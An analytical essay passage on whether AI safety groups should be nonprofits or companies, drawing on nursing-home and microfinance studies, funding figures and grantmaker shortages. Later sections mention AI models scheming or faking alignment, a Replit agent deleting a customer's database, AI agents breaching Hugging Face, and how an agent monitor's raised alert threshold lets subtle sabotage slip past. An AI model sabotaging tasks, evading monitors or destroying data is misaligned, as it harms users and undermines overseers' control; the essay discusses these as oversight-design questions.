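*Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes*, a study of 10,168 homes, compared for-profits with other homes that charged similar prices. For-profits scored lower in 23 of 30 comparisons, which covered six categories of quality in each of five price bands. The significant gaps were mainly among cheaper homes, and there were none in the most expensive band. Cheaper homes probably have to spend less on care to make a profit, while more expensive homes have enough money for both. But all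 the gaps were small. Ownership and price together explained only about 3% of the variation in quality, so knowing a home's legal form would help a family very little in judging its quality.

In Sweden, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes in resources or procedures. The public sector still owned most of the buildings that private operators ran, which leaves nonprofit and for-profit operators less room to differ.

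Even death rates can be misleading if they leave out residents who die in hospital. *Facility ownership and mortality among older adults residing in care homes* describes an Illinois study in which for-profit homes had 3% lower mortality. That study counted only deaths inside the home, and for-profits were more likely to send dying residents to hospital.

#### Private equity

The most alarming result on nursing homes concerns ownership by private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and usually a lot of debt, aiming to sell them at a profit within several years. These firms owned less than 1% of skilled nursing facilities in the United States in 2005 and 9% by 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021).

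Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, used Medicare records to study how private equity ownership of nursing homes affected patients. Private equity homes took in healthier people, which made the homes look safer than they were. To correct for this, the study used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects which home a patient enters but does not itself affect whether the patient survives. The distance between a patient's house and each nearby home is a typical choice. After this correction, the study found that private equity ownership raised mortality by 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell.

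The estimate compares private equity homes with other for-profit homes, so it doesn't show that for-profit homes are 11% deadlier than nonprofits. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) explains that this was possible because so many American nursing homes are for-profit. The comparison separates private equity's effect from that of an ordinary profit motive. The estimate also applies only to patients whose choice of home the instrument could influence, and Gupta and colleagues describe the harm as falling on a subset of patients.

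A founder could reasonably worry more about this finding than about Devereaux's 2%, because patients' chances of survival differed noticeably between for-profit homes with the same legal form, depending on who bought them.

### Microfinance

Microfinance lenders make small loans, often without collateral, to people whom ordinary banks won't serve. Charities started most of the early ones. By the 1990s donors were urging lenders to become profitable and attract investors, arguing that donations would never be enough to reach everyone who wanted a loan. Critics feared mission drift, with lenders moving towards richer customers.

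#### Who gets the loans

In *Microfinance Meets the Market* (2009), Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch used accounts from 2002 to 2004 to compare 346 lenders, which together had nearly 18 million borrowers. Almost half the lenders were non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which are nonprofits, and a tenth were microfinance banks, which are usually for-profit. The table gives figures for the median lender of each type, with dollar amounts adjusted for local prices.

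| | NGO | Microfinance bank |
|---|---|---|
| Average loan, as a share of a poor household's yearly income | 48% | 224% |
| Women as a share of borrowers | 85% | 52% |
| Yearly interest rate after inflation | 25% | 13% |
| Operating cost per dollar lent | 26 cents | 12 cents |
| Operating cost per borrower | $156 | $299 |
| Number of borrowers | 7,400 | 20,300 |

The NGOs charged interest rates almost twice as high as the banks did because they made small loans, and a lender has to do much of the same work for every loan, whatever its size. If checking and collecting a loan costs $50, the lender needs 25% interest on a $200 loan just to cover that work, but only 5% on a $1,000 loan. Even at the higher rates, many NGOs still needed subsidies.

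Nonprofits in this sample could support themselves on fees without moving to richer customers. More than half the NGOs covered their costs, and those that did served much the same people as other NGOs. The median loan at profitable NGOs was 60% of a poor household's income, against 294% at profitable banks. Profitable NGOs served about eight million borrowers, twice as many as profitable banks. These results may not hold more widely, because the sample consisted of leading lenders that volunteered their data and paid more attention to finances than most.

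Loan size is only a rough guide to borrowers' poverty, since a poor person can take a large loan. Comparing NGOs with banks also doesn't isolate the effect of legal form, because founders may choose the form that suits the borrowers they already want to serve, such as a charity for lending to street sellers or a bank for lending to shopkeepers.

#### A second look at subsidy

Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch returned to the subject in *The Microfinance Business Model* (2017), using data on 1,335 lenders from 2005 to 2009. They counted subsidies that accountants usually miss. For example, if a development agency lends a microfinance lender $1,000 at 2% when the local market rate is 12%, they counted the $100 a year it saves in interest as a subsidy. They treated donated capital the same way.

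In the 2009 paper the median bank had received no subsidy, but under the researchers' new measure the average subsidy was $578 per borrower at commercial microfinance banks and $174 at NGOs. NGOs still got slightly more per dollar lent, an average of 18.4 cents against 14.5 according to a World Bank summary, but the banks made much larger loans, so their subsidy per borrower was higher. By conventional accounting, lenders that made a profit served 67% of borrowers. That figure fell to 36% when the researchers counted the full cost of the lenders' cheap capital.

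The banks' low interest rates also depended on their large loans. For small loans, they charged more than NGOs and had higher costs. The NGOs seem to have become good at the small loans they specialised in.

The 2017 paper comes closer to isolating the effect of legal form when it compares 300 for-profit and 101 nonprofit non-bank lenders, a group that fell between the NGOs and the banks. The for-profits and nonprofits in this group made loans of similar size, charged similar interest and had similar costs per dollar lent. This suggests that the type of business a lender chose mattered more than whether it could pay out profits.

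#### What commercial money changed

Supporters and critics of commercial lending argue over Banco Compartamos, a Mexican lender that began as an NGO. It grew from 60,000 customers in 2000 to more than 800,000 in 2007, when insiders sold 30% of their holdings in a public share offering that soon valued the bank at $1.6 billion. At the time, its customers paid 94% annual interest, including tax. Muhammad Yunus, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Grameen Bank, the microfinance lender he founded, said the news had shocked him. Supporters replied that without the profits, hundreds of thousands of customers would have had worse options.

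According to Cull and colleagues, Compartamos funded its growth largely from profits it had kept, so borrowers paid for most of the expansion. A nonprofit can keep its profits too, and the economists think the bank could have charged less and still grown, though a little more slowly.

D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues (2016), in *From NGOs to banks*, provide better evidence than a single case. They studied 66 NGOs that became shareholder-owned lenders and, as with the hospital conversions, compared each with its own past. Interest rates fell by 5.9 percentage points. The researchers attribute 3.9 points of that fall to the conversion and the rest to a general decline. They also attribute a 1.1-point fall in operating costs to the conversion. The lenders took in more commercial loans and savings deposits, relied less on donations, and reached more customers.

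The average loan also rose from $566 to $1,368, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Mersland, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the lenders might have moved to richer customers, or might finally have had enough money to give the same customers the loans they needed. The average alone isn't enough to tell whether either explanation is right. Most of the lenders came under banking regulation when they changed form. In many countries only regulated institutions may take savings deposits, so some of the benefits came from the licence and not from having shareholders.

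Drift was not universal. Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, studied 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008 and found that the average loan hadn't grown, even though average incomes in developing countries nearly doubled. The data came from rating agencies, which makes it more reliable than lenders' own reports.

Although the average stayed steady, lenders that made more profit per customer made larger loans. Mersland and Strøm estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in profit per customer raises the average loan by about 54%, while the same increase in cost per customer raises it by about 85%. They standardised all their variables, so these figures probably mean 54% and 85% of a standard deviation in loan size. They conclude that people worried about drift should pay more attention to costs than to profits. The estimates are uncertain, because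 profit, cost and loan size all affect one another and the statistical tools for separating their effects were weak. But the conclusion is plausible, because a lender that finds a cheaper way to collect $20 a month can afford to keep its poorest customers.

Reaching more people does not necessarily help them. Cull and colleagues cite six randomised trials that found only small average effects of access to microcredit. Compartamos took part in one of the trials, which found no benefit to its borrowers' incomes.

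### How far this applies to AI safety

We can infer almost nothing about AI safety from the sizes of these effects. Devereaux could pool deaths because hospitals record them and a death is the same outcome at each one. There are far fewer AI safety organisations, they make very different things, and nobody can count the disasters that a piece of research prevented. The people who benefit are also harder to identify than a nursing home's residents, because a published finding about deceptive agents may protect people who have never heard of the group that produced it.

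The evidence applies best to work that has customers and a measure of performance. The four engineers' monitoring software would be a little like dialysis in this respect, because buyers could test it with planted sabotage. For-profit dialysis centres did well on laboratory measures but had fewer patients on transplant waiting lists, which suggests paying attention to whatever the measures leave out. A monitoring company might likewise become excellent at catching the kinds of sabotage that customers test for and put off work on the kinds nobody knows how to imitate.

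Microfinance helps show which customers a company would leave out. Suppose the monitoring software costs $40,000 to install and support for any customer. A bank running 10,000 agents could easily pay that, but a university laboratory running 20 couldn't. Investors' money would help the engineers reach more banks, but it wouldn't make the laboratory profitable to serve. Whatever form the engineers chose, somebody would have to subsidise the laboratory or find a cheaper way to install the software. A donor who gave the company money for this purpose would also want to know which customers it subsidised.

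Contract failure should be more serious for published research than for nursing homes, where a resident's family can at least visit. That is a reason to expect legal form to matter more for research than it did in these studies, but none of them tested this. Funders who choose nonprofits for this work are therefore relying mainly on theory, and would do well to fund repeats of a few of the experiments.

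## Raising money and hiring staff

The four engineers need money before they have anything to publish or sell. Suppose they need $1.5 million for the first year, mostly for salaries and computing power. As a charity they would ask a grantmaker for it, and as a company they would sell shares to investors. The money would pay for the same work either way, but the investors would own part of the company, while a grantmaker would own no part of the charity.

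### A grant and an equity round

Suppose the charity sends a foundation its proposal in January. A grantmaker reads it, interviews the engineers, calls people who have worked with them, and tries to judge whether the research would make AI safer. The grant arrives in April. The engineers spend it on a year of experiments, publish the results, and apply again before it runs out. The second application probably needs less checking because the grantmaker now knows the team.

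When a nonprofit spends a grant on research, it gains a finding and a track record, but these bring in more money only if they impress a grantmaker. Manifund puts the gap between fundraising rounds at three to twelve months. It adds that grantmakers' feedback is slow and indirect because they often have to reason about what future people would want.

The company sells a fifth of its shares for $4 million, which values the business at $20 million. Its investors mainly want to know whether monitoring could become a big business. Suppose the company spends $1 million of their money on serving 25 banks, at $40,000 each, and each bank pays $60,000 a year. The company receives $1.5 million, which is enough to serve 37 banks the next year, and those banks pay enough for it to serve 55 the year after. It can keep funding its growth from revenue for as long as it can find more banks.

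A nonprofit could reinvest its fees in the same way, but it would start without the investors' $4 million, and few lenders would lend to four people with a prototype. If it began with a $250,000 gift, it could serve six banks in its first year. If it then reinvested everything at the same rate, it would serve 28 banks in its fifth year, roughly the number the company started with.

If sales go well, the company can sell more shares at a higher price. Selling new shares equal to 15% of the enlarged company would cut the founders' 80% to 68%. The investors will eventually want to sell their shares, which affects what the company chooses to work on. If sales go badly, the company has to raise money on promises or close. Manifund points out that a startup without revenue depends on the trust of venture capitalists instead of grantmakers. It notes that Google began without a business model but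 had a product people wanted, and that founders without such a product may be better off with a nonprofit.

### How much money each side has

Venture capitalists put about $190 billion into AI in 2025. Much of it went to a few companies that build the most capable models, but businesses selling AI safety products and services have raised sums that are large by charities' standards. Irregular, which tests the security of AI models, raised $80 million in September 2025. Goodfire, which sells tools for understanding what happens inside a model, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Manifund also lists Apollo Research, which began as a nonprofit, and Gray Swan among the firms that sell safety services. For comparison, Flapping Airplanes, an AI research startup that does not specialise in safety, raised $180 million in a single round.

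Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is probably the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. AI safety gets only part of these totals, which also cover causes such as global health and farm animal welfare.

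Other funders are smaller but growing. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, and the running total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give about $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million.

In November 2025, Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. It was one of the largest grants to a single AI safety group. After a swarm of AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that this kind of safety infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

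Goodfire's funding round was about four times the size of Redwood's grant. But Redwood didn't have to sell equity to get the money, and it doesn't have to turn its research into a business large enough to repay investors. A team whose research no customer would pay for can't raise much venture capital, even in a $190 billion market.

### Gifts that depend on AI shares

Philanthropists may soon have far more to give. Berger told Smith that AI wealth could add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy, as much as four or five Gates Foundations spend. He based this on a model by Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. She estimated that AI companies' stock market listings would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion.

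The projection in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) covers all causes, so it is a weak guide to how much AI safety groups will get. It also depends heavily on OpenAI, because almost 60% of the total is the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in the company, which Ransohoff valued at about $220 billion. OpenAI hasn't listed its shares yet and plans to do so in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

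Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026. It priced its shares at $83 and eventually raised $93.5 billion, the most of any stock market listing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). According to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026), the charitable money would come from three sources. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit, employees have pledged some of their own shares, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they give. TechCrunch valued the three sources together at $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95.

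Nearly all of this is in Anthropic shares, so its value moves with their price. The shares fell to about $76 on November 24, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). At that price, the three sources would be worth $125 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026) gave a price of $112.71 on December 2, at which the sources would be worth $185 billion. The $60 billion difference is thirty times what Coefficient expected to give in 2026.

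The seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. TechCrunch's estimate excludes these pledges. Canelakes notes that they are voluntary and revocable, according to Anthropic's filing.

Most of these shares can't reach a charity yet. Many employees can't sell or donate most of theirs until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Some donors will then use donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity that give them a tax deduction immediately and let them recommend grants later. The law sets no deadline for those grants. According to Fortune (2026), only about a quarter of the money in such funds goes out each year. If that rate applied to $20 billion of new deposits, charities would get $5 billion in the first year.

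Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. If investors lost faith in AI because the systems proved dangerous, the groups best placed to investigate might lose donors at the same time.

Founders can't escape this risk just by forming a company. Between October 6 and November 20, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 47.5% and the Nasdaq index fell 17.9% (Bomey 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Inquisitr warns that a long slump in Anthropic's shares could also hurt private startups. If it did, the engineers' company would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same $4 million, and customers that had cut their AI budgets might buy less monitoring. Earned income can also depend on the same donors. Manifund suggests that AI safety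 groups charge one another for services such as shared offices, but a group that rents out offices still depends on grants if its tenants use grants to pay the rent.

Sam Bankman-Fried was a leading backer of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each donation, before he went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency business. The head of an animal research charity told Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Ten donors who all hold Anthropic shares offer less protection than their number suggests, because a fall in the share price would affect them all. Keeping a year of expenses in cash would protect the engineers better.

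### What the tax deduction is worth

Manifund calculates what the deduction for charitable gifts is worth to a project whose donor pays tax at 37%. To invest $63 in a company, this donor has to earn $100 and pay $37 in tax. The donor could instead give the whole $100 to a charity and owe no tax on it. The charity gets

1/(1 − 0.37) = 1.59

times as much, or 59% more.

Manifund thinks a company's chance of growing can easily outweigh this. It supposes that being a for-profit adds a 10% chance of becoming ten times as large, which it says is "worth way more" than the deduction. If the project otherwise stays at size 1, its expected size as a company is

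0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9.

The company's 1.9 is only about a fifth more than the nonprofit's 1.59, so "way more" overstates Manifund's own numbers. The company does more good overall if each of its dollars does more than about 84% (1.59/1.9) as much good as a dollar spent by the nonprofit.

Small changes to the assumptions also change the answer a lot. The first row of the table uses Manifund's numbers, and each of the other rows changes one assumption. The last column shows how much good each dollar at the company must do, relative to a dollar at the nonprofit, for the two to break even.

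| Assumption | Nonprofit's expected size | Company's expected size | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's example | 1.59 | 1.90 | 84% |
| The company has a 5% chance of growing tenfold | 1.59 | 1.45 | 110% |
| The company has a 20% chance of growing tenfold | 1.59 | 2.80 | 57% |
| The nonprofit has a 5% chance of growing tenfold, and the company 15% | 2.31 | 2.35 | 98% |
| The company also has a 20% chance of closing | 1.59 | 1.70 | 94% |

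The fourth row matters most if philanthropy is about to expand. Manifund wrote of an additional 10% chance, so the nonprofit may also have some chance. If the nonprofit's chance is about 6% or higher, the company no longer has the larger expected size.

The tax figure needs adjusting as well. A 2025 law limits the deduction's value to 35% for people in the top bracket from 2026, which lowers the multiplier from 1.59 to 1.54. But donors from AI companies will often give shares, and for them the tax advantage can be larger. Take an employee whose shares are worth $100 and cost her almost nothing. If she sold them she would pay up to $23.80 in federal tax and keep $76.20. If she gives them to a charity, it gets the full $100 and she can save $35 on her other income, so the gift costs her only $41.20. The charity receives $2.43 for every dollar she gives up. That is more than 1.9, even before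 Anthropic adds any matching shares. (The law caps how much a donor can deduct in one year, so very large gifts get less.)

Other donors get no new deduction. Any deduction for a foundation's money was available when its donor gave to the foundation, so the 59% doesn't apply to the foundation's grants. Charity status is still useful to the applicant, because many grantmakers fund only or mainly 501(c)(3) organisations.

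Manifund's comparison also leaves out that investors get shares for their money, while donors get nothing back. People will therefore put more into a promising company than they would give away, and this difference can matter far more than the tax rate. Goodfire's investors, for example, were not choosing between investing $150 million and donating $238 million.

The hardest assumption to check is that a dollar does as much good when the organisation is ten times the size. If the engineers' company grew by selling to banks and never served the university laboratory, its later dollars might do much less good than its first ones. But a company watching agents at 500 businesses might learn about kinds of sabotage that a small research group would never see. Founders should probably spend more time on this question than on the tax calculation.

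### Can grantmakers keep up?

Manifund's other argument for companies is that there may be too few grantmakers. In its post of July 17, 2026, it says AI safety has relied on a small set of highly trusted grantmakers, and it doubts their number can grow a hundredfold if funding does. A company with paying customers can grow without waiting for a grantmaker to read its proposal.

Grantmakers describe the shortage in similar terms. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, by a member of Coefficient's staff, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but very few people can find and vet projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. This is a recruitment notice, so the writer had a reason to make the job sound important. A former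 Coefficient grantmaker also argues, in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, that more grantmakers would bring in more money, because donors give more readily when somebody can check the projects.

A commenter who works in philanthropy replied that Manifund's post had drawn the wrong conclusion. The commenter argued that if donors are about to have far more money, grantmakers should become faster and more willing to pay for rapid growth, which would remove much of the reason for avoiding the nonprofit form. The commenter thought the next few years might be the easiest time in history to found an ambitious nonprofit.

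One of the post's authors replied that two Manifund projects had been stuck for weeks to months in what he called "funder chicken". One funder asks why another isn't paying, and the second asks the same about the first, because each hopes to save its money for something else. Venture capitalists, by contrast, compete on price and speed, because an investor who hesitates may lose the chance to buy shares in a good company.

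He proposed that new projects become companies and raise money from many small investors, while big philanthropies offer prizes and pay for good work after it has succeeded. If a foundation promised $10 million for a method that reliably detects a certain kind of sabotage, an investor might put $2 million into the engineers' company for a share of the prize, even if no business would buy the method. The foundation would no longer need to predict who will succeed, but it would need skilled people to judge whether someone had, which he conceded was far from trivial.

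The critic also doubted that venture capital makes better use of people's time. By the critic's rough estimate, which came from an AI model, venture firms invest $4 million to $8 million a year per employee. Coefficient makes about $1 billion in grants with 170 staff, or $5.9 million per employee. If the estimate is roughly right, venture capital moves more money mainly because it employs far more people, and philanthropy could also grow by hiring.

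If a tenth of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $4 billion a year, enough to occupy about 130 grantmakers handling $30 million each, or nearly 700 employees at Coefficient's average for its whole staff. Hiring that many is possible, but probably not by the spring of 2027. Busy managers find it hard to review a grantmaker's judgement, so organisations hire cautiously and take a long time to let new people decide alone.

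More money won't speed up a funder that is slow for other reasons. Manifund's other author suspected that grantmakers hold back mainly because they fear funding harmful or low-quality work. This caution is useful when a bad project can do real damage, and venture capitalists have less of it because they can lose no more than they invest. But the critic has a good answer to funder chicken, because a funder with more money than good projects gains little by waiting for another funder to pay.

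The critic's case is stronger for 2028 than for today, because a team that needs $1.5 million next month can apply only to the grantmakers that exist now. A team that already has a customer may get money sooner from an investor, but if the work has no customer, a slow grantmaker is still the better prospect.

### Paying staff

Organisations doing AI safety research often compete with AI companies for staff. METR, a nonprofit, tests AI models for dangerous abilities and assesses developers' safety arguments. Those arguments increasingly depend on details of how companies train their models, so METR needs people who might otherwise work at the companies. In a fundraising appeal, METR said that hiring excellent researchers and engineers is its central constraint, and that the money it can raise limits this hiring to some degree, especially given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies.

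High salaries use up grants quickly. A grant the size of Redwood's pays for 120 years of work by a researcher who costs $300,000 a year, but only 36 years if the researcher costs $1 million. Governments have the same problem, and Berger told Smith that public AI safety institutes had struggled to keep their staff.

A startup can offer shares to make up for a lower salary. Suppose the engineers' company is worth $20 million when it gives an early employee 1% of its shares, worth $200,000 on paper. Over five years, new share sales shrink the stake to 0.7%. The employee then gets $3.5 million if somebody buys the company for $500 million, and nothing if it fails. With a 10% chance of the sale and a 90% chance of failure, the shares are worth $350,000 on average, or $70,000 for each year of work.

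A nonprofit could match the average value of the shares with an extra $70,000 a year in salary, and a cautious employee would prefer the cash. But for ten employees it would have to raise $700,000 more every year, whether or not the project succeeded. A company pays nothing for the shares at the start, and a buyer pays for them only if the company does well. Shares also attract people who think the company's chances are much better than 10%, and a startup probably wants some of them.

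A startup that offers equity is still at a disadvantage when competing for staff with a company like Anthropic, whose shares are now publicly traded. Pollard reports that many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees will become millionaires. Once the restrictions on selling end, they can sell their shares on any trading day, while a startup's employees may wait years to learn whether their stakes are worth anything.

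Manifund also argues that companies have more freedom to pay market rates without scrutiny. The legal limit on charity pay is looser than this suggests, because a board can consider what for-profit employers pay when it judges whether a salary is reasonable. The critic who commented on Manifund's post noted that the chief executive of the Gates Foundation earns $1.7 million a year. The tax on very high pay adds $147,000 to a salary of that size, which a rich foundation can afford. A small charity's board might still hesitate to offer a high salary, because donors can look it up.

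The difference in pay is greatest for founders. Someone who builds a company and sells it may become rich enough to fund other projects, as Moskovitz did, while someone who builds an equally useful charity leaves with a reputation and any savings from their salary. The Manifund piece argued that successful founders should have this money so they could fund others without having to persuade a grantmaker. The critic agreed that charities reward great success poorly, but thought wealth was weak evidence of good judgement and suggested giving successful founders a budget for making grants. Founders couldn't spend that budget on themselves, so it would do more to give them influence than to make up for lower pay.

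Nonprofits might find it easier to hire once the restrictions on Anthropic employees selling their shares end. Some of these employees will have enough money that they no longer care much about salary, so a charity could recruit people it could never have afforded before.

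## How customers, investors and grantmakers steer the work

Whoever pays the four engineers will influence what they build, usually without giving them instructions. Suppose they have formed a company that serves 25 banks, each paying $60,000 a year, and one engineer is free for the next year. She could build a detector for agents that leak customers' data, which would attract ten more banks and bring in $600,000 a year. Or she could build one for agents that secretly sabotage safety research inside the companies developing them. Only two AI developers want that detector, so it would bring in $120,000 a year.

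The team thinks the sabotage detector matters more, but they build the leak detector first because they need the money to hire another engineer. They plan to build the sabotage detector the next year, but then they face much the same choice. After five years they have an excellent leak detector and no sabotage detector, though they never decided against building one. This gradual shift towards whatever pays is called mission drift, which critics also feared in microfinance.

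A charity can drift from its purpose too. Suppose a grantmaker pays for the sabotage detector and judges the team mainly by its papers. Writing a second paper about the detector would help the next grant application more than spending four months persuading a developer to install it. After five years, the charity could have published many papers without anyone running the detector.

Manifund thinks any organisation's goals tend to drift towards its incentives. It jokes that the incentives would match an altruistic mission perfectly only if the money came from "impact certificates bought by God". An impact certificate is a claim to the credit for a good deed. The people who actually pay for AI safety work all have limited knowledge, and most also want other things.

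### What each payer can judge

| Payer | How soon the payer reacts | What the payer judges | Where this can part from reducing AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Seconds to months | Whether the product is worth its price to them | They may not care about harm to anyone else |
| Investors | Mostly at funding rounds, often a year or more apart | Whether the business could become very valuable | A small market isn't worth serving, however dangerous its AI systems are |
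| Grantmakers | Three to twelve months | Whether the work will make AI safer | They can be wrong, and they see more proposals and reports than results |

Customers react fastest, and they know whether a product has solved their own problem. Manifund likes its 5% fee for this reason. If donors stop finding the platform useful, they will stop using it and Manifund will lose its income. Manifund considers this a better test of its value than an estimate by an overworked junior grantmaker.

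*There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* makes the broader claim that organisations able to live off revenue will probably put effort in better places than support organisations "spending other people's money". A bank spending its own money on its own agents has good reason to check what it gets, but it checks for benefits to the bank. A grantmaker has less reason to check carefully, because it spends somebody else's money for somebody else's benefit, but it is at least trying to judge whether the work benefits others.

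Kat Woods, who advises people on AI safety careers, thinks this difference should usually decide which form a founder chooses. Woods argues that grantmakers distort an organisation's incentives slightly, because they also want to improve the world and only pull the work towards their own opinion of how to do it. Customers distort them "massively", because they want their own lives to be better right away. Woods therefore tells founders to try a nonprofit first, and thinks a company makes sense if the work is expensive and the few funders who could afford it have said no.

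One commenter, who had long worked with nonprofit boards and funders, replied that Woods had left out feedback. A nonprofit can spend years on work that sounds good to funders but changes nothing, and the commenter believed this was the most common outcome for new nonprofits. The commenter argued that a team achieves nothing if it designs a brilliant test for dangerous AI behaviour and no developer adopts it, so trying to sell the test is close to the mission. Woods answered that customers will teach the team to make tests that sell, and those tests may have nothing to do with catastrophic risks.

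A made-up example shows when frequent customer feedback helps. Suppose a grantmaker's yearly decision moves a charity 8 points closer to doing what reduces risk, while customers move a company only 3 points closer but do so every quarter. The company gains 12 points a year, 4 more than the charity. If customers instead pull the company 1 point the wrong way each quarter, it loses 4 points a year, and if they did so every week it would lose 52. Fast feedback is an advantage only if what customers want helps the mission at least a little, so founders should work out whether it does before asking how quickly customers will respond.

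### Hobbhahn's case for safety products

Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who use them. In January 2026, as Apollo was becoming a PBC, Hobbhahn (2026) argued in *The case for AGI safety products* that in some areas of AI safety, customer demand does steer companies toward work that improves safety. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can competently run research projects that would take a human expert six months or longer. An AGI safety product makes such systems meaningfully safer and also makes a profit.

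Hobbhahn's condition is that the incentives customers create are close enough to the incentive to reduce extreme risks. Otherwise, he calls such products an actively bad idea, because they pull people away from more useful work. He thinks the gap has narrowed since late 2024, when researchers began to see what he calls "baby versions" of failures that theorists had predicted, such as models that scheme against their instructions or pretend to share their developers' aims. Ordinary users now encounter some of these problems too. He mentions an AI agent made by the software company Replit that deleted a customer's database.

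Hobbhahn's case depends on two kinds of transfer, the first of which is from today's AI systems to later ones. He expects AI that can automate research to be a scaled-up version of current models, with improvements in memory and continual learning that don't change the basic design. A tool that works on today's agents would then need to be adapted but not rebuilt from scratch. Even if people can no longer read a model's reasoning, he expects the code and commands it sends to other systems to stay readable for longer. He says that anyone who thinks safety requires a theoretical breakthrough should reject his argument, and he is less sure that it applies to superintelligence.

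The other transfer is from common problems to rare, grave ones. Plenty of businesses will pay to stop a model leaking their secrets, but few need to know whether an AI system is scheming inside the company that built it. Hobbhahn concedes that these problems mostly don't overlap, but he sees two exceptions. Sometimes the same method could help with both, as a good technique for reading a model's internal workings might. And sometimes solving the common problem also helps with the grave one. For example, a bank that limits which files a dishonest employee can open also limits what a misaligned AI agent can do with that employee's account.

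Hobbhahn thinks theoretical AI safety research would suffer from a need to make money, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center, two groups known for theory, probably shouldn't be companies. He says the same of most AI governance work. He thinks other safety research might earn enough to support a small consultancy but never enough to interest investors.

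### Monitoring software as a test

Hobbhahn's best example is monitoring for AI agents. His reasons, given in a shorter version of his essay, are that many businesses will want to monitor their agents and that better methods carry over to new kinds of failure. He adds in the longer version that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

The four engineers' software is this kind of product, so we can use it to work out what would transfer. Suppose the banks' agents carry out a million tasks a month. In 1,000 of them an agent accidentally leaks data, and in one an agent deliberately sabotages the task and hides what it did. The software catches 95% of the leaks but has only a 50% chance of catching the sabotage, which is subtler. It also raises 1,000 false alarms. The banks' staff therefore check about 1,950 alerts a month, which takes 325 hours at ten minutes each.

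Much of what the engineers learn from the leaks would help with sabotage, which supports Hobbhahn's claim about methods. They learn how to collect logs without slowing the agents down, what normal work looks like, and how to measure false alarms. With 1,000 leaks a month, they can also tell quickly whether a software change was an improvement, but with sabotage they get only about twelve cases a year and may never hear about the ones they missed.

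Then the banks complain about false alarms, and the engineers raise the level of suspicion that triggers an alert. False alarms fall from 1,000 to 400, while the number of leaks caught falls only from 950 to 940. The banks are happy because they save about 100 hours of checking. But careful sabotage looks only slightly suspicious, so the chance of catching it falls from 50% to 20%. The software now catches a case of sabotage about once every five months instead of every two, and no bank notices the difference.

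Although the same software serves both customers and the mission, it became more useful to customers and less useful for the mission. The engineers could prevent this by keeping a lower alert threshold for anything that resembles sabotage and planting fake cases to test the software. But the banks would then have to spend more hours on alerts that almost never turn out to be real, and many would rather buy a competitor's product that raises fewer alerts.

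An AI developer might accept those extra hours more readily than a bank, because sabotage inside its own research could do it far more harm. So the case for monitoring needs more than broad demand. It is stronger if developers are among the customers, or if an insurer or regulator requires other customers to look for rare failures.

### Why not leave it to profit-seekers?

Hobbhahn argues that it wouldn't go well if people who care about safety worked only on what the market neglects and left profitable safety products to people who care only about money. Customers might pay for a product once it exists, but nobody may have much reason to create it, and he thinks the market could take years to develop by itself. The people who understand the risks best mostly work at nonprofits or AI developers, so an ordinary business would struggle to hire them. Protection against catastrophic risks is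 needed before the first disaster, when no customer is demanding it. Founders who care about the mission are also more likely to resist when profit pulls the company away from it.

The last two reasons are hard to reconcile with his condition. If customers' incentives were close to the mission, the founders' motives wouldn't matter much. In the monitoring example they matter a lot, because only someone who cares about sabotage would keep the lower threshold. Both claims can be true if the gap between customers' incentives and the mission is small enough for committed founders to cover out of profits, but this makes the case narrower than it first looks. It also makes the outcome depend on who controls the company in ten years.

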